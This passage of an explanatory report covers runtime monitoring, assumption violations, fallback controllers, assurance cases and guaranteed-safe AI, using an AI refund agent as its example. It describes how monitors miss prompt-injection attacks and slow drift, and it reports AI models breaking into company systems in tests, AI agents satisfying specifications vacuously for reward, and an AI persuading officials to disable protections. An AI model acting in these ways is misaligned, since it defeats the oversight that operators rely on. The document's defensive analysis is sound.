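A monitor cannot react to events it does not observe. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no harmful tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others worked through the text of its reply. Similarly, the rule set for τ²-bench left out rules that required facts from the company's database. If the retailer's monitor does not receive messages from banks, it cannot detect that a bank has reversed a payment.

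Runtime checks also cannot observe intentions. In the other 18% of missed attacks, the agent made a harmful call with values that were legitimate in themselves, so the call looked like one an honest user might have requested.

A monitor that compares each period with the one before can miss slow drift. Suppose the retailer raises an alarm whenever the agent refuses 10% more claims than in the previous week. If refusals grow by 3% a week, the alarm will never go off, even though refusals will double in 24 weeks. If the retailer instead compared each week with a fixed period, such as the one in which the engineers measured A1, the alarm would go off after four weeks. Bensalem and colleagues say that operating an AI agent safely requires monitoring whether it is still in the conditions it was designed for.

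A monitor also depends on assumptions. ContrAgent relies on the software around it to report every event faithfully, and Xiao and colleagues leave the protection of that channel to others. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) studies channels that lose, repeat, corrupt or reorder events. For example, messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and gaps in the data from drones can cause false readings. The effect of these faults depends on the property being checked. A monitor that checks for any wrong limit gives the same verdict if events arrive twice or in the wrong order, but a lost event can hide the only violation. A monitor that counts claims can raise a false alarm if some arrive twice. For the two-day rule, losing the approver's decision causes a false alarm, while losing the message that a case has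 arrived means the case is never checked.

Ruchkin and colleagues describe monitoring other monitors' assumptions as a long-term goal. Until that is possible, the retailer can at least test whether its monitors still work, since a lack of alarms may mean either that a monitor has nothing to report or that it has crashed. Once a day, its engineers could send a wrong limit to a test copy of the agent and check that an alarm follows within a minute. If no alarm follows, they should treat A2 as unmonitored since the last successful test.

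## What still holds after an assumption fails

Suppose the contract for an air traffic control system requires it to serve every arriving plane in time, provided that fewer than 100 arrive at once. If more arrive, the assumption fails, and the system can stop serving planes altogether without violating the contract. Bloem and colleagues, who give this example, would rather it ignored one plane or responded to all of them a little more slowly. If the planes are easy to handle, it should serve them all as usual. A monitor can report that there are too many planes, but whoever writes the contract has to decide what the system should do then.

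### Four goals

Bloem and colleagues propose four goals for such a system:

- *Be correct*: fulfil the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold.
- *Don't be lazy*: when the assumptions fail, still fulfil the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible.
- *Never give up*: if no strategy can ensure the guarantees, try to fulfil them anyway, since the worst case may not happen.
- *Cooperate*: where possible, allow or help the environment to keep the assumptions true.

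They use payoffs to compare some of these goals. The numbers only rank the outcomes within each column:

| Assumption | Guarantee | Be correct | Don't be lazy | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| true | false | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| false | true | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| false | false | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first column is the plain contract, under which three of the outcomes are equally good. In the second, the system gains by fulfilling its guarantee even after the assumption has failed. In the third, the worst outcome is for both the assumption and the guarantee to fail, so a coach who promised to win if nobody got injured would do better to lose without injuring anyone than to injure a player and lose.

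The goal "never give up" applies when the system cannot be sure of succeeding. Suppose a robot must keep handing parts to a worker who may or may not reach for them. No strategy ensures a handover, but holding out a part at every step is better than never doing so. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds in every environment where the other does, and in at least one more. The robot should use a strategy that no other dominates. None of the 11 approaches that Bloem and colleagues compared in 2014 met all four goals.

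Under a plain contract, if an assumption covers a whole year and fails in January, the component has no obligations for the rest of the year. *DCSYNTH* (2017), a paper on generating controllers, includes a stricter rule that the guarantee must hold whenever the assumption currently holds, even if it failed earlier. The retailer gets much the same effect by applying G1 to each day separately.

### Assuming less

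The retailer can prevent some failures by weakening an assumption as far as the guarantee allows. G1 permits 50 false payments a day, and the agent's check lets through at most 20% of false claims, so G1 holds for up to 250 false claims a day. The retailer could replace A1, which limits false claims to 2% of the day's total, with a limit of 250. If 240 of 10,000 claims are false, A1 is false, but the new assumption is true and the agent pays at most 48 of them. The change has no drawback, and it works even if nobody notices that the share went above 2%.

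After an unexpected violation, engineers may have to weaken an assumption further than they had planned. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) gives the example of a program that shares a data connection between two devices. The program must eventually grant every request, never serve both devices at once, and grant nothing while the connection is locked. The contract assumes that the connection is never locked, but then a lock occurs. If the assumption were simply deleted, the program could not meet all three guarantees, because the connection could stay locked forever. An earlier repair method therefore also deleted the rule against granting access during a lock. A better repair is to assume that the connection always becomes available again, which preserves every guarantee.

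Their software searches for repairs of this kind. It preserved all the original guarantees in five case studies, while deleting whole assumptions lost guarantees in three of them. But it examined more than 4,500 candidate contracts for a mine pump and is too slow to use while a system is running, so engineers would have to predict likely failures and prepare the repairs in advance.

Georgescu and colleagues also argue against weakening assumptions more than the observed violation requires, because doing so can sacrifice guarantees unnecessarily. This is compatible with the usual preference for the weakest assumption, which applies when the guarantee is fixed, as with the retailer's limit of 250. After a violation, the guarantee itself may have to change, and weakening the assumption further can make that change larger.

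### Recovering between violations

A system is k-resilient if it can withstand up to k violations of the assumption in quick succession, recover, and then withstand k more. The contract has to define how long recovery takes, which in DCSYNTH's version is b consecutive steps in which the assumption holds.

Suppose the refund agent asks the policy service for the limit every minute and uses the value that at least two of the last three replies share. While the true limit stays at 200 euros, a single wrong reply of 2,000 has no effect. Two wrong replies among the last three would change the limit, so the agent needs two correct replies after each wrong one, which gives k = 1 and b = 2. However, a genuine change of limit takes effect a minute late.

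The benefit can be enormous. Huang, Schewe and colleagues (2012), in *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults*, calculate it for a 20-hour flight on which a part fails every ten hours on average and repair takes 36 seconds:

| Failures the aircraft can withstand | Risk if this is the total for the flight | Risk if this is the number at one time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 14.3% | about 2 in a billion |

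The calculation assumes that failures occur independently and that the aircraft detects and repairs them reliably. The first assumption may be reasonable for worn-out parts, but not for failures caused by a fraud ring. If its members learned that two wrong limits in a row defeat the agent, they would try to cause both.

### Keeping the damage in proportion

Robust synthesis is for violations that make it impossible to meet the guarantee in full. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that must grant each request from two clients in the next step but never serve both clients at once. The assumption is that the clients never make requests at the same time. An ordinary synthesis tool can produce a program that, after one pair of simultaneous requests, never grants a request again. The robust version grants one of the two requests, drops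 the other and then continues normally.

Their tool ensures that a finite number of errors by the environment causes only a finite number by the system. A stronger requirement limits the ratio:

system errors ≤ k × environment errors.

Meeting either requirement takes a larger program. With ten clients, the robust program had 90,215 lines instead of 1,072, and generating it took 58 minutes instead of less than a second. In simulations, the program usually made at most one error before recovering.

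Similarly, once the day's false claims exceed 250, G1 no longer has to hold, but the refund agent should still pay at most 20% of them. If it receives 400, it pays at most 80. The plain contract would let it pay every further false claim, so losses would grow five times as fast. The retailer can add the 20% limit as a separate guarantee that relies on A4 and A7 but not on A1.

The ratio is useful only if the errors are comparable. Paying one false claim for 600 euros is worse than paying five for 20 euros each, so the retailer might count euros instead of claims. Counting also doesn't work for promises that something will *eventually* happen.

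### Contracts for changing conditions

*Contracts of Reactivity* (Phan-Minh and Murray, 2019) discusses a car park where robots fetch customers' cars. The contract promises a maximum waiting time if each robot works at a certain speed. If one car runs out of fuel and delays its robot, the assumption is false, and all the other robots may abandon their work without violating the contract. The promised waiting time also has to allow for the slowest acceptable robot, even on days when every robot is fast.

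One proposed kind of contract lists its assumptions, its guarantees, how one assumption may replace another, and which guarantee applies at each stage. The retailer's contract could require the agent to decide small claims immediately while the policy service works, and to hold all claims while the service is down. It would also list the service's changes from working to down and back.

This requires the system to know which assumption currently holds. Phan-Minh and Murray therefore do not allow two assumptions in a contract to start with the same observation. The retailer can meet this condition for an outage, but not for the share of false claims, because the first claim of the day looks the same whether 2% or 4% of the day's claims will be false.

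One test of the idea simulated two robots on three islands, where bridges and the buttons that control them could fail. Software took about 40 minutes to check 72 combinations of positions and failures against seven tasks, and it reduced the combinations to nine cases. Given that one button might fail, the software found a plan that protected all the tasks by never letting both robots be on the home island at once. Preparing for a failure can therefore mean changing what the system does before anything fails.

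### Automated recovery for robots

*Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes a method that doesn't require anyone to list the failures in advance. When the monitor detects a violation, the software relaxes the assumption to include what just happened. For example, "the cone never moves" becomes "the cone never moves, except from here to there". If the robot can no longer complete its task, the software looks for new movements by modifying existing ones and then builds a new plan.

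In one demonstration, a robot carried a cup between two tables in a room set up like a factory. It recovered when someone moved a stone onto a table it needed, when the cup became empty on the way, and when a cone blocked its path. Finding the new movements took 16, 10.7 and 95 seconds.

The method has to search through more possibilities in larger workspaces. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to suggest new movements and formal methods to check them. If a suggestion fails, the model receives an explanation of the problem and tries again. This repaired the plan in 35 of 36 runs across 12 different violations. Without the explanations, the success rate fell from 97% to 72%. The older method did not finish within 50 minutes in any of the larger workspaces.

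Recovery fails if the robot's motors or sensors cannot carry out a correct plan. It is also impossible if the violation has already broken a safety rule, for example because an obstacle has moved into the area where the robot is standing. Meng and Kress-Gazit left violations of assumptions about people to future work. The refund agent could not recover this way from a rise in false claims, because rearranging its existing actions would not reveal which claims are false.

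### Switching to a simpler controller

A robot can wait 95 seconds for a new plan only if waiting is safe. Otherwise it needs a fallback that is ready before the failure. The best-known design is Simplex, from the 1990s. An advanced controller that nobody has fully verified normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified one stands by. A decision module switches to the simpler controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

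Suppose a tank holds 1,000 litres, at most 10 litres flow in each second, and the simple controller needs five seconds to close the valve. If the decision module checks the level once a second, it has to switch at 940 litres, because up to 10 litres can arrive before the next check and another 50 while the valve closes. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same kind of margin, calculated from how fast the system can change and how long each step lasts.

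If 15 litres a second flow in, the level can reach 1,030 litres and the tank overflows, even though both controllers and the decision module work as designed, because the fallback depends on the same assumption about the inflow as the advanced controller. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives the switching rule from a component's assumptions about its environment, so engineers using this method should check which of those assumptions the fallback still depends on.

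Simplex also assumes that the decision module and the simple controller keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating system crash can stop either one and leave the machine unprotected. A second copy of the same program would contain the same faults. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering work, says the established defence against such faults in nuclear plants is to use different designs.

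Engineers disagree about how much they must prove about the backup controller. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school mainly verifies the simple backup controller and the switching logic, while another requires no proof that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) takes the second approach and checks the controllers' commands while the system runs. In simulations, this prevented collisions between groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The method avoids a difficult proof about the backup, but it still needs correct checks and an accurate model of the aircraft.

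Applying Simplex to language models is harder, and *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question because these agents fail through errors of reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit mistakes in their code. Whether Simplex works for the refund agent depends on the guarantee. A simple program can add up the money paid so far and stop the agent before the total reaches a limit, but it can't tell when the agent is about to believe a false story.

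### When stopping is dangerous

The fallback for a self-driving car is a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing down and stopping. Under the UN rules for lane-keeping systems, the car can do this in its lane with its hazard lights on. This assumes the brakes and steering still work, the car can follow the lane, and the traffic behind has time to react. A car that stops just after a bend on a motorway, or on a railway crossing, may be in more danger than before. The hard shoulder is often safer, but reaching it requires more steering and more information about other traffic.

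A fallback can also start when it should not. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the taxi pulled over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a side collision, but in this case the taxi should have stayed where it was.

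Aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the fallback in Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, is to roll and pull up. Even a fallback that prevents a crash may leave the system unable to finish its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most runtime assurance checks cover immediate dangers such as collisions, not whether the vehicle can still complete its journey.

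Stopping refunds doesn't put anyone in physical danger, but it makes honest customers wait, which is hazard H3. When a customer cancels an online purchase, EU law generally requires a refund within 14 days. The retailer could have staff decide all the claims instead, but at five minutes each, 10,000 claims a day would take about 104 people working eight hours. Ten people could decide only 960, and the queue would grow by more than 9,000 a day. The retailer should therefore choose in advance which claims staff will decide first, such as those closest to the legal deadline.

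### Detected and silent failures

Simplex, reactive contracts and automated repair act only once someone or something detects the failure, so they do nothing after a silent one. If the policy service returns a believable but wrong limit, the agent keeps using it, and a verified fallback stays idle. Weaker assumptions, a vote among three replies and a bound on the ratio of errors can still work, because they are already in effect when the failure happens.

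After a silent failure, a guarantee is certain to survive only if its proof never used the assumption that failed. If U is the set of assumptions that the proof uses and F is the set that have failed, the proof still supports the guarantee when

U ∩ F = ∅.

U has to include even the assumptions that nobody wrote down, such as the one that the payment program runs at all.

Since nobody knows F in advance, the guarantees against the most serious harms should rely on the fewest assumptions. The number of assumptions is only a rough guide to risk, because one assumption about thousands of strangers can be riskier than five about well-tested software. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) offers a more exact comparison for small models by calculating how far the environment can depart from its expected behaviour before a guarantee fails. Engineers can then check whether a critical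 guarantee still holds under a departure that breaks a less important one.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that language-model agents need several layers of protection, because nobody can list all their possible failures in advance. Several layers are better than one only if they rely on different assumptions. If the refund agent's check, its supervisor program and its spending limit all take the amount from the same record, an error in that record defeats all three.

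### Three levels for the refund agent

The retailer can arrange its guarantees in three levels, with the most serious loss at the bottom:

| Level | Guarantee | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 50 false claims are paid in a day | A1, A4 and A7 |
| 2 | every refund matches a recorded purchase, is no higher than its price, is paid once, and needs approval if it is above the limit in force | A2 and A11: the sales and refund records are correct |
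| 3 | at most 650,000 euros in refunds are paid in a day | A12: refunds can come only from a separate balance that starts the day with at most 650,000 euros, receives no more money that day and cannot go below zero |

Suppose the average refund is 50 euros. The agent decides 12,500 claims on its busiest days, and paying all of them would cost 625,000 euros, which leaves a small reserve under the cap. Without the cap, 12,500 false claims of 200 euros each could cost 2.5 million euros in a day before any of them needed approval.

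The cap must not depend on the agent's own arithmetic. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) gives the example of two agents that share a $100,000 budget and can together exceed it if they act independently and spend at the same time. Several copies of the refund agent could do the same if each checked the day's total before the others had recorded their payments. To prevent this, the retailer can have its payment provider take all refunds from the separate balance. Once that balance is empty, no refund goes out, whatever the agents have calculated.

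Now suppose the assumptions fail one after another and nobody notices. Each row includes the failures above it:

| New failure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1: 400 of 10,000 claims are false | lost, up to 80 false payments | holds | holds |
| A4: AI agents file 1,000 more false claims, and half get through | lost, up to 580 false payments | holds | holds |
| A2: the policy service returns 2,000 euros instead of 200 | lost | refunds between 200 and 2,000 euros no longer need approval, the rest holds | holds |
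| A11: someone adds invented purchases to the records | lost | lost | holds |
| A12: someone switches on automatic top-ups for the balance | lost | lost | lost |

In the second row, the 580 false payments cost about 29,000 euros at the average refund, and no customer can get back more than the price of a recorded purchase. After the fourth failure, a thief no longer needs to have bought anything, but the retailer still cannot lose more than 650,000 euros in a day. The fifth failure removes that daily limit too. The retailer should therefore require two people to approve any change to the balance's settings, neither of whom should be able to change the agent.

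The cap is much weaker against a slow loss. On an ordinary day, 9,800 honest refunds cost about 490,000 euros, which leaves 160,000 for fraud before the balance runs out. Over 30 days, fraud could reach 4.8 million euros. A second cap of 16 million euros a month would limit fraud to 1.3 million, because honest refunds use 14.7 million. It would need adjusting before Christmas, when more customers return things.

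Level 3 limits how much money leaves, but not who receives it. If false claims use up the balance first, honest customers get nothing that day. Before refilling the balance, the finance department should find out why it ran out, because an automatic refill every morning would let the same fraud take up to 650,000 euros each day.

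## Judging a guarantee that rests on unchecked assumptions

Suppose the retailer applies for insurance against losses from its refund agent and describes the agent as "provably safe". The insurer's reviewer has neither the time nor the access to repeat the engineers' work, but can ask them six questions:

1. What exactly did you prove, and about which model?
2. Which assumptions connect that model to the real system?
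3. What evidence supports each assumption?
4. How would anyone notice if one of them failed?
5. What would still hold after that?
6. Who answers for each assumption, and for the losses if it is false?

Asking these questions in order saves work. The others can't be answered unless someone can say what was proved, and a reviewer who starts with the evidence may spend a week on test results for an assumption that the guarantee doesn't use.

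Engineers often prove less than the announcement suggests. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, software that lets one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. Cody Gunton later reported that the project had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system, with some known limits, and that reviewers had since found further, previously unknown gaps.

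### Two carefully stated claims

The seL4 project sets a better example by listing the assumptions behind its proof. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. It has a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what their specification says. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof depends on about 340 lines of low-level assembly code being correct (on ARM processors), the hardware working as modelled, and no device overwriting the kernel's memory. It also assumes that the kernel has loaded correctly, so it doesn't cover about 1,200 lines of start-up code. Reviewers should look especially for assumptions about the starting state, because the survey by Li and colleagues found that safety was the most common guarantee but often depended on where the system started.

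One assumption on the list is false, as the seL4 developers admit. The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could escape, but the model leaves out timing, so an attacker might learn something from how long an operation takes. The proof is still useful because a reader can tell which leaks it rules out. The developers add that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people have to validate them by means other than proof.

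Even a good list can mislead someone who applies it to the wrong system. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not give you a verified kernel, because the proofs cover only certain configurations. Building on a verified configuration also does not make the whole system verified.

The second example dates from October 2026, when Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs, all written by the AI model Claude, of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work used to take experts years. The proofs start from existing fuzz tests, programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry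 Points* (2026), the proof for each test program that Claude verified shows that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB. The proof assumes that the program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a version of Linux that behaves as modelled.

A company that uses one of these libraries on an ordinary server probably runs a different binary, compiled for a different processor, and may call functions that the test never reaches. The proof also doesn't cover older copies of the library if Claude had to patch a bug to finish it. The library could also return wrong answers without crashing. An image library that turned every picture upside down might satisfy the theorem. The result is still impressive, since an ordinary fuzz test tries only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Anthropic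 is also publishing specifications for programs it could not prove safe, so reviewers can see where the method failed.

Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, describes the habit behind such statements, which is to say what you verified, against which specification, and whom or what the user still has to trust. Bhargavan's company began rewriting the documentation of its verified libraries this way in February 2026.

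### A verdict on the refund agent

For G1, the engineers' proof is the multiplication that ends in 50 false payments on the busiest days. The retailer enforces the number of claims in software. The two percentages depend on A1, A4 and A7, and the reviewer would find the following evidence for these assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence | Main weakness | Time to notice a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
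| A1: at most 2% of claims are false | random samples of claims | a whole quarter without a bad day would still allow about 3% of days to be bad | a week |
| A4: customers' AI agents are truthful | a monthly check of returned goods | misses staged damage and parcels falsely reported missing | a month or more |
| A7: at most 20% of false claims pass | 36 of 250 false claims passed | supports a long-run rate of up to 19%, not a daily maximum | a week |

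The weakness in A7 matters more than it may seem. If the long-run rate were 19%, the agent would pay more than 50 false claims on about three in ten of the busiest days, when 250 claims arrive. The retailer can say it expects G1 to hold on most days, but it can't say that G1 provably holds.

The cap of 650,000 euros a day is better supported. It follows from A12, the separate refund balance, which the reviewer can check in an afternoon by reading the payment provider's settings and trying to overdraw a test account. To catch later changes, such as automatic top-ups, the retailer should have a program compare the current settings with the approved ones every morning.

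The reviewer would also find two omissions. The register stops at A8 because the engineers added A9 to A12 later. These four assumptions have no owner and no recorded evidence, although the cap depends on A12 and the monthly limit on large unjustified refunds depends on A9. The older omission is that the contract still has no guarantee against H3, honest customers going unpaid. Customers therefore have no protection from an agent that refuses every claim, which the insurer might not mind.

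A reasonable verdict is to insure the agent until 30 June, when the evidence expires, on three conditions. Each assumption needs a named owner, a person and not a department. The contract needs a further guarantee, for example that the agent pays at least 98% of justified claims within 14 days. And the retailer has to replace "provably safe" with something like this:

> We can pay out at most 650,000 euros in refunds a day, provided that refunds come only from the separate balance. Based on samples, we expect to pay at most 50 false claims on most days until 30 June. We have not proved this, and if customers' AI agents lie to us, we may not find out for a month.

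This would look worse in an advertisement, but the insurer can calculate a premium from it.

### Recording the doubts

For a larger system, the answers to the six questions usually go into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Its writers divide the main claim into smaller ones until they have some evidence for each. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing these arguments, has a separate symbol for assumptions, so a reader can see where the argument relies on something it does not support. An assurance case also shows which conclusions lose their support if an assumption is false, which a simple list such as an assumption register does not.

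Better cases also record the arguments against them. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University developed a method called eliminative argumentation, in which authors write down every reason for doubt they can think of and then try to eliminate it. They call these reasons defeaters and distinguish three kinds. For A7, they might be:

- *Rebutting*, which attacks the claim: last week 26% of false claims got through.
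- *Undermining*, which attacks the evidence: the sample contains only false claims that investigators recognized, so the most convincing ones are missing from it.
- *Undercutting*, which attacks the step from the evidence to the claim: 14% over a quarter does not show that every day stayed below 20%.

The retailer could answer the second doubt by adding false claims that its own staff invent, as it does for the approver, and the third by keeping daily figures. Until then, both doubts stay marked as open in the document.

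The reliability of an assurance case depends on the honesty of the people who write it. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the fire hazard. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it presented the work as finished. A reviewer can test for this attitude by asking which doubts led to a change in the design. If none did, the people who wrote the case probably didn't look very hard for hazards.

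### Guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of argument could support a strong guarantee for an advanced AI system in an open environment. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) say it could, and propose building the argument from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, either with a proof or with a bound on the probability of a violation.

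Dalrymple and colleagues begin with the limits of testing. Testers can find failures, but they can't show that none remain, especially when an adversary is also looking for them. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and failures fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory. Max Tegmark, a co-author, argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without such bounds already are.

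The main objection is much older than the proposal. Brian Cantwell Smith's essay *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) begins with an American radar station in Greenland that reported a massive Soviet missile attack in October 1960 after its radar detected the rising moon. Smith argued that a correctness proof compares a program with a specification, and both are descriptions that people wrote. The program then acts on the world, including whatever the descriptions left out. Logicians have good theories of how programs relate to models, but nothing comparable for how models relate to the world. If nobody thought of the moon, a proof that the software met its specification would not have prevented the alarm.

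Dickson (2024) illustrates the objection with examples in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. Engineers formally verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of that risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Dickson argues that predicting whether an unfamiliar virus harms people would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even with a valid proof about a DNA synthesizer, a buyer couldn't easily tell whether a particular machine was the one the proof described.

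#### Can anyone validate the world model?

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated much of this. Every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, they reply, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least

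(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This is correct, but it also means that a small daily chance of error compounds quickly. If the retailer's model has a 1% chance of being wrong on any given day, the formula guarantees a 91-day quarter with a probability of only 40%. The 1% has to come from observation, because no proof can supply it.

They concede that a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both accurate and understandable. They instead specify a set of things that people might do, without probabilities, and require the guarantee to hold for all of them. In the refund agent example, if customers may file any claims they like, the daily cap still holds, but G1 does not. To prove G1, the modeller has to exclude days on which more than 2% of claims are false, which means assuming A1 again. The method is valuable because it reliably separates the guarantees that depend on people's honesty from those that don't,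 but it provides no evidence that people are honest.

They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must have one. But such a system only needs a model that is right about the plan it carries out, and a guarantee requires one that covers every harmful plan.

#### Do narrow guarantees help?

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replied in the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. He agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but argued that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones that can be verified. He wants to protect the infrastructure that a hostile AI would attack or need, using software with no security holes and hardware that provably limits how much computing an AI can use. Another commenter said Dickson had exaggerated the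 proposal. According to this commenter, its supporters had asked for synthesizers that cannot make certain listed pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body.

The critics accept that such proofs are possible but question how much they would achieve. One pointed out that a programmer can prove that a program has no buffer overflows, a common memory error. It is far harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server through a series of innocent-looking requests, because the proof would have to describe everything the program might damage. Another objected that an AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge" and said that the intended final design requires all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure. The design therefore depends on an assumption about every government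 and company in the world. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* also welcomes verified software but does not treat it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

The supporters have since taken different approaches. Dalrymple has led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British government programme to develop the tools the 2024 paper calls for. Yoshua Bengio, also a co-author, founded the organization LawZero in 2025 to build an AI that pursues no goals of its own and estimates how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm. LawZero's approach relies on a learned estimate, whereas the original proposal's preferred method was a proof. Tegmark's group has extracted the algorithm a small neural network had learned for addition, rewritten it as ordinary code and proved it correct for all numbers.

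The best evidence for narrow guarantees comes from AI companies. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports that AI agents at Google proved key security properties of the unmodified machine code behind the messaging app Signal. In 2024 Omohundro relayed a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and expected this to make such applications possible. That expectation was right for software. Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs, but not with modelling physics, biology or people, and the Signal and library proofs don't contradict that.

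Narrow guarantees reduce some important risks. When Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests in 2026, the missing protection was a narrow guarantee that the test machines had no route to the internet. Engineers can check that without a model of human society. The supporters' case is much weaker when harm depends on people's decisions, such as when an AI persuades an official to switch off a protection. Whether narrow guarantees are enough therefore depends on how many dangerous paths bypass the protected components, and neither side has a way to count them.

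### What cheaper proofs change

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would transform the economics of verification, and that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, trusted program checks every proof and makes the model try again when one is invalid. A year later, this transformation had largely happened. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a billion lines of proof code for Anthropic's library project alone, but is still not reassured when told that a system is "formally verified".

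When proving that A implies G takes little effort, the remaining work is in the definitions. A computer can check the Signal proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines, but people have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor that the proofs rest on. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that preparing such definitions for human auditors took more effort than the proofs.

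Language models are much less reliable at this part. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a benchmark in which leading models wrote formal descriptions of existing programs. The descriptions were almost always grammatical, but scored only about 46% for agreement with what the programs did. In another test, researchers gave a model the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model's formal version required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false statement becomes provable. This is vacuous satisfaction again, and rewarding an AI agent for finishing proofs encourages more of it.

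For the retailer, a perfect proof would eliminate days when the assumptions hold and the agent still fails, but it wouldn't make customers more honest. But engineers who can get a proof overnight can discharge more assumptions about their own software, such as the program's part of A2. They can also find and delete unneeded assumptions more quickly, which leaves the investigators less to test. The reviewer should then ask for the record of one real day when every remaining assumption held and the agent paid some justified claims. If the retailer can't produce one, the contract may be as empty as the theorem about 3ˣ.
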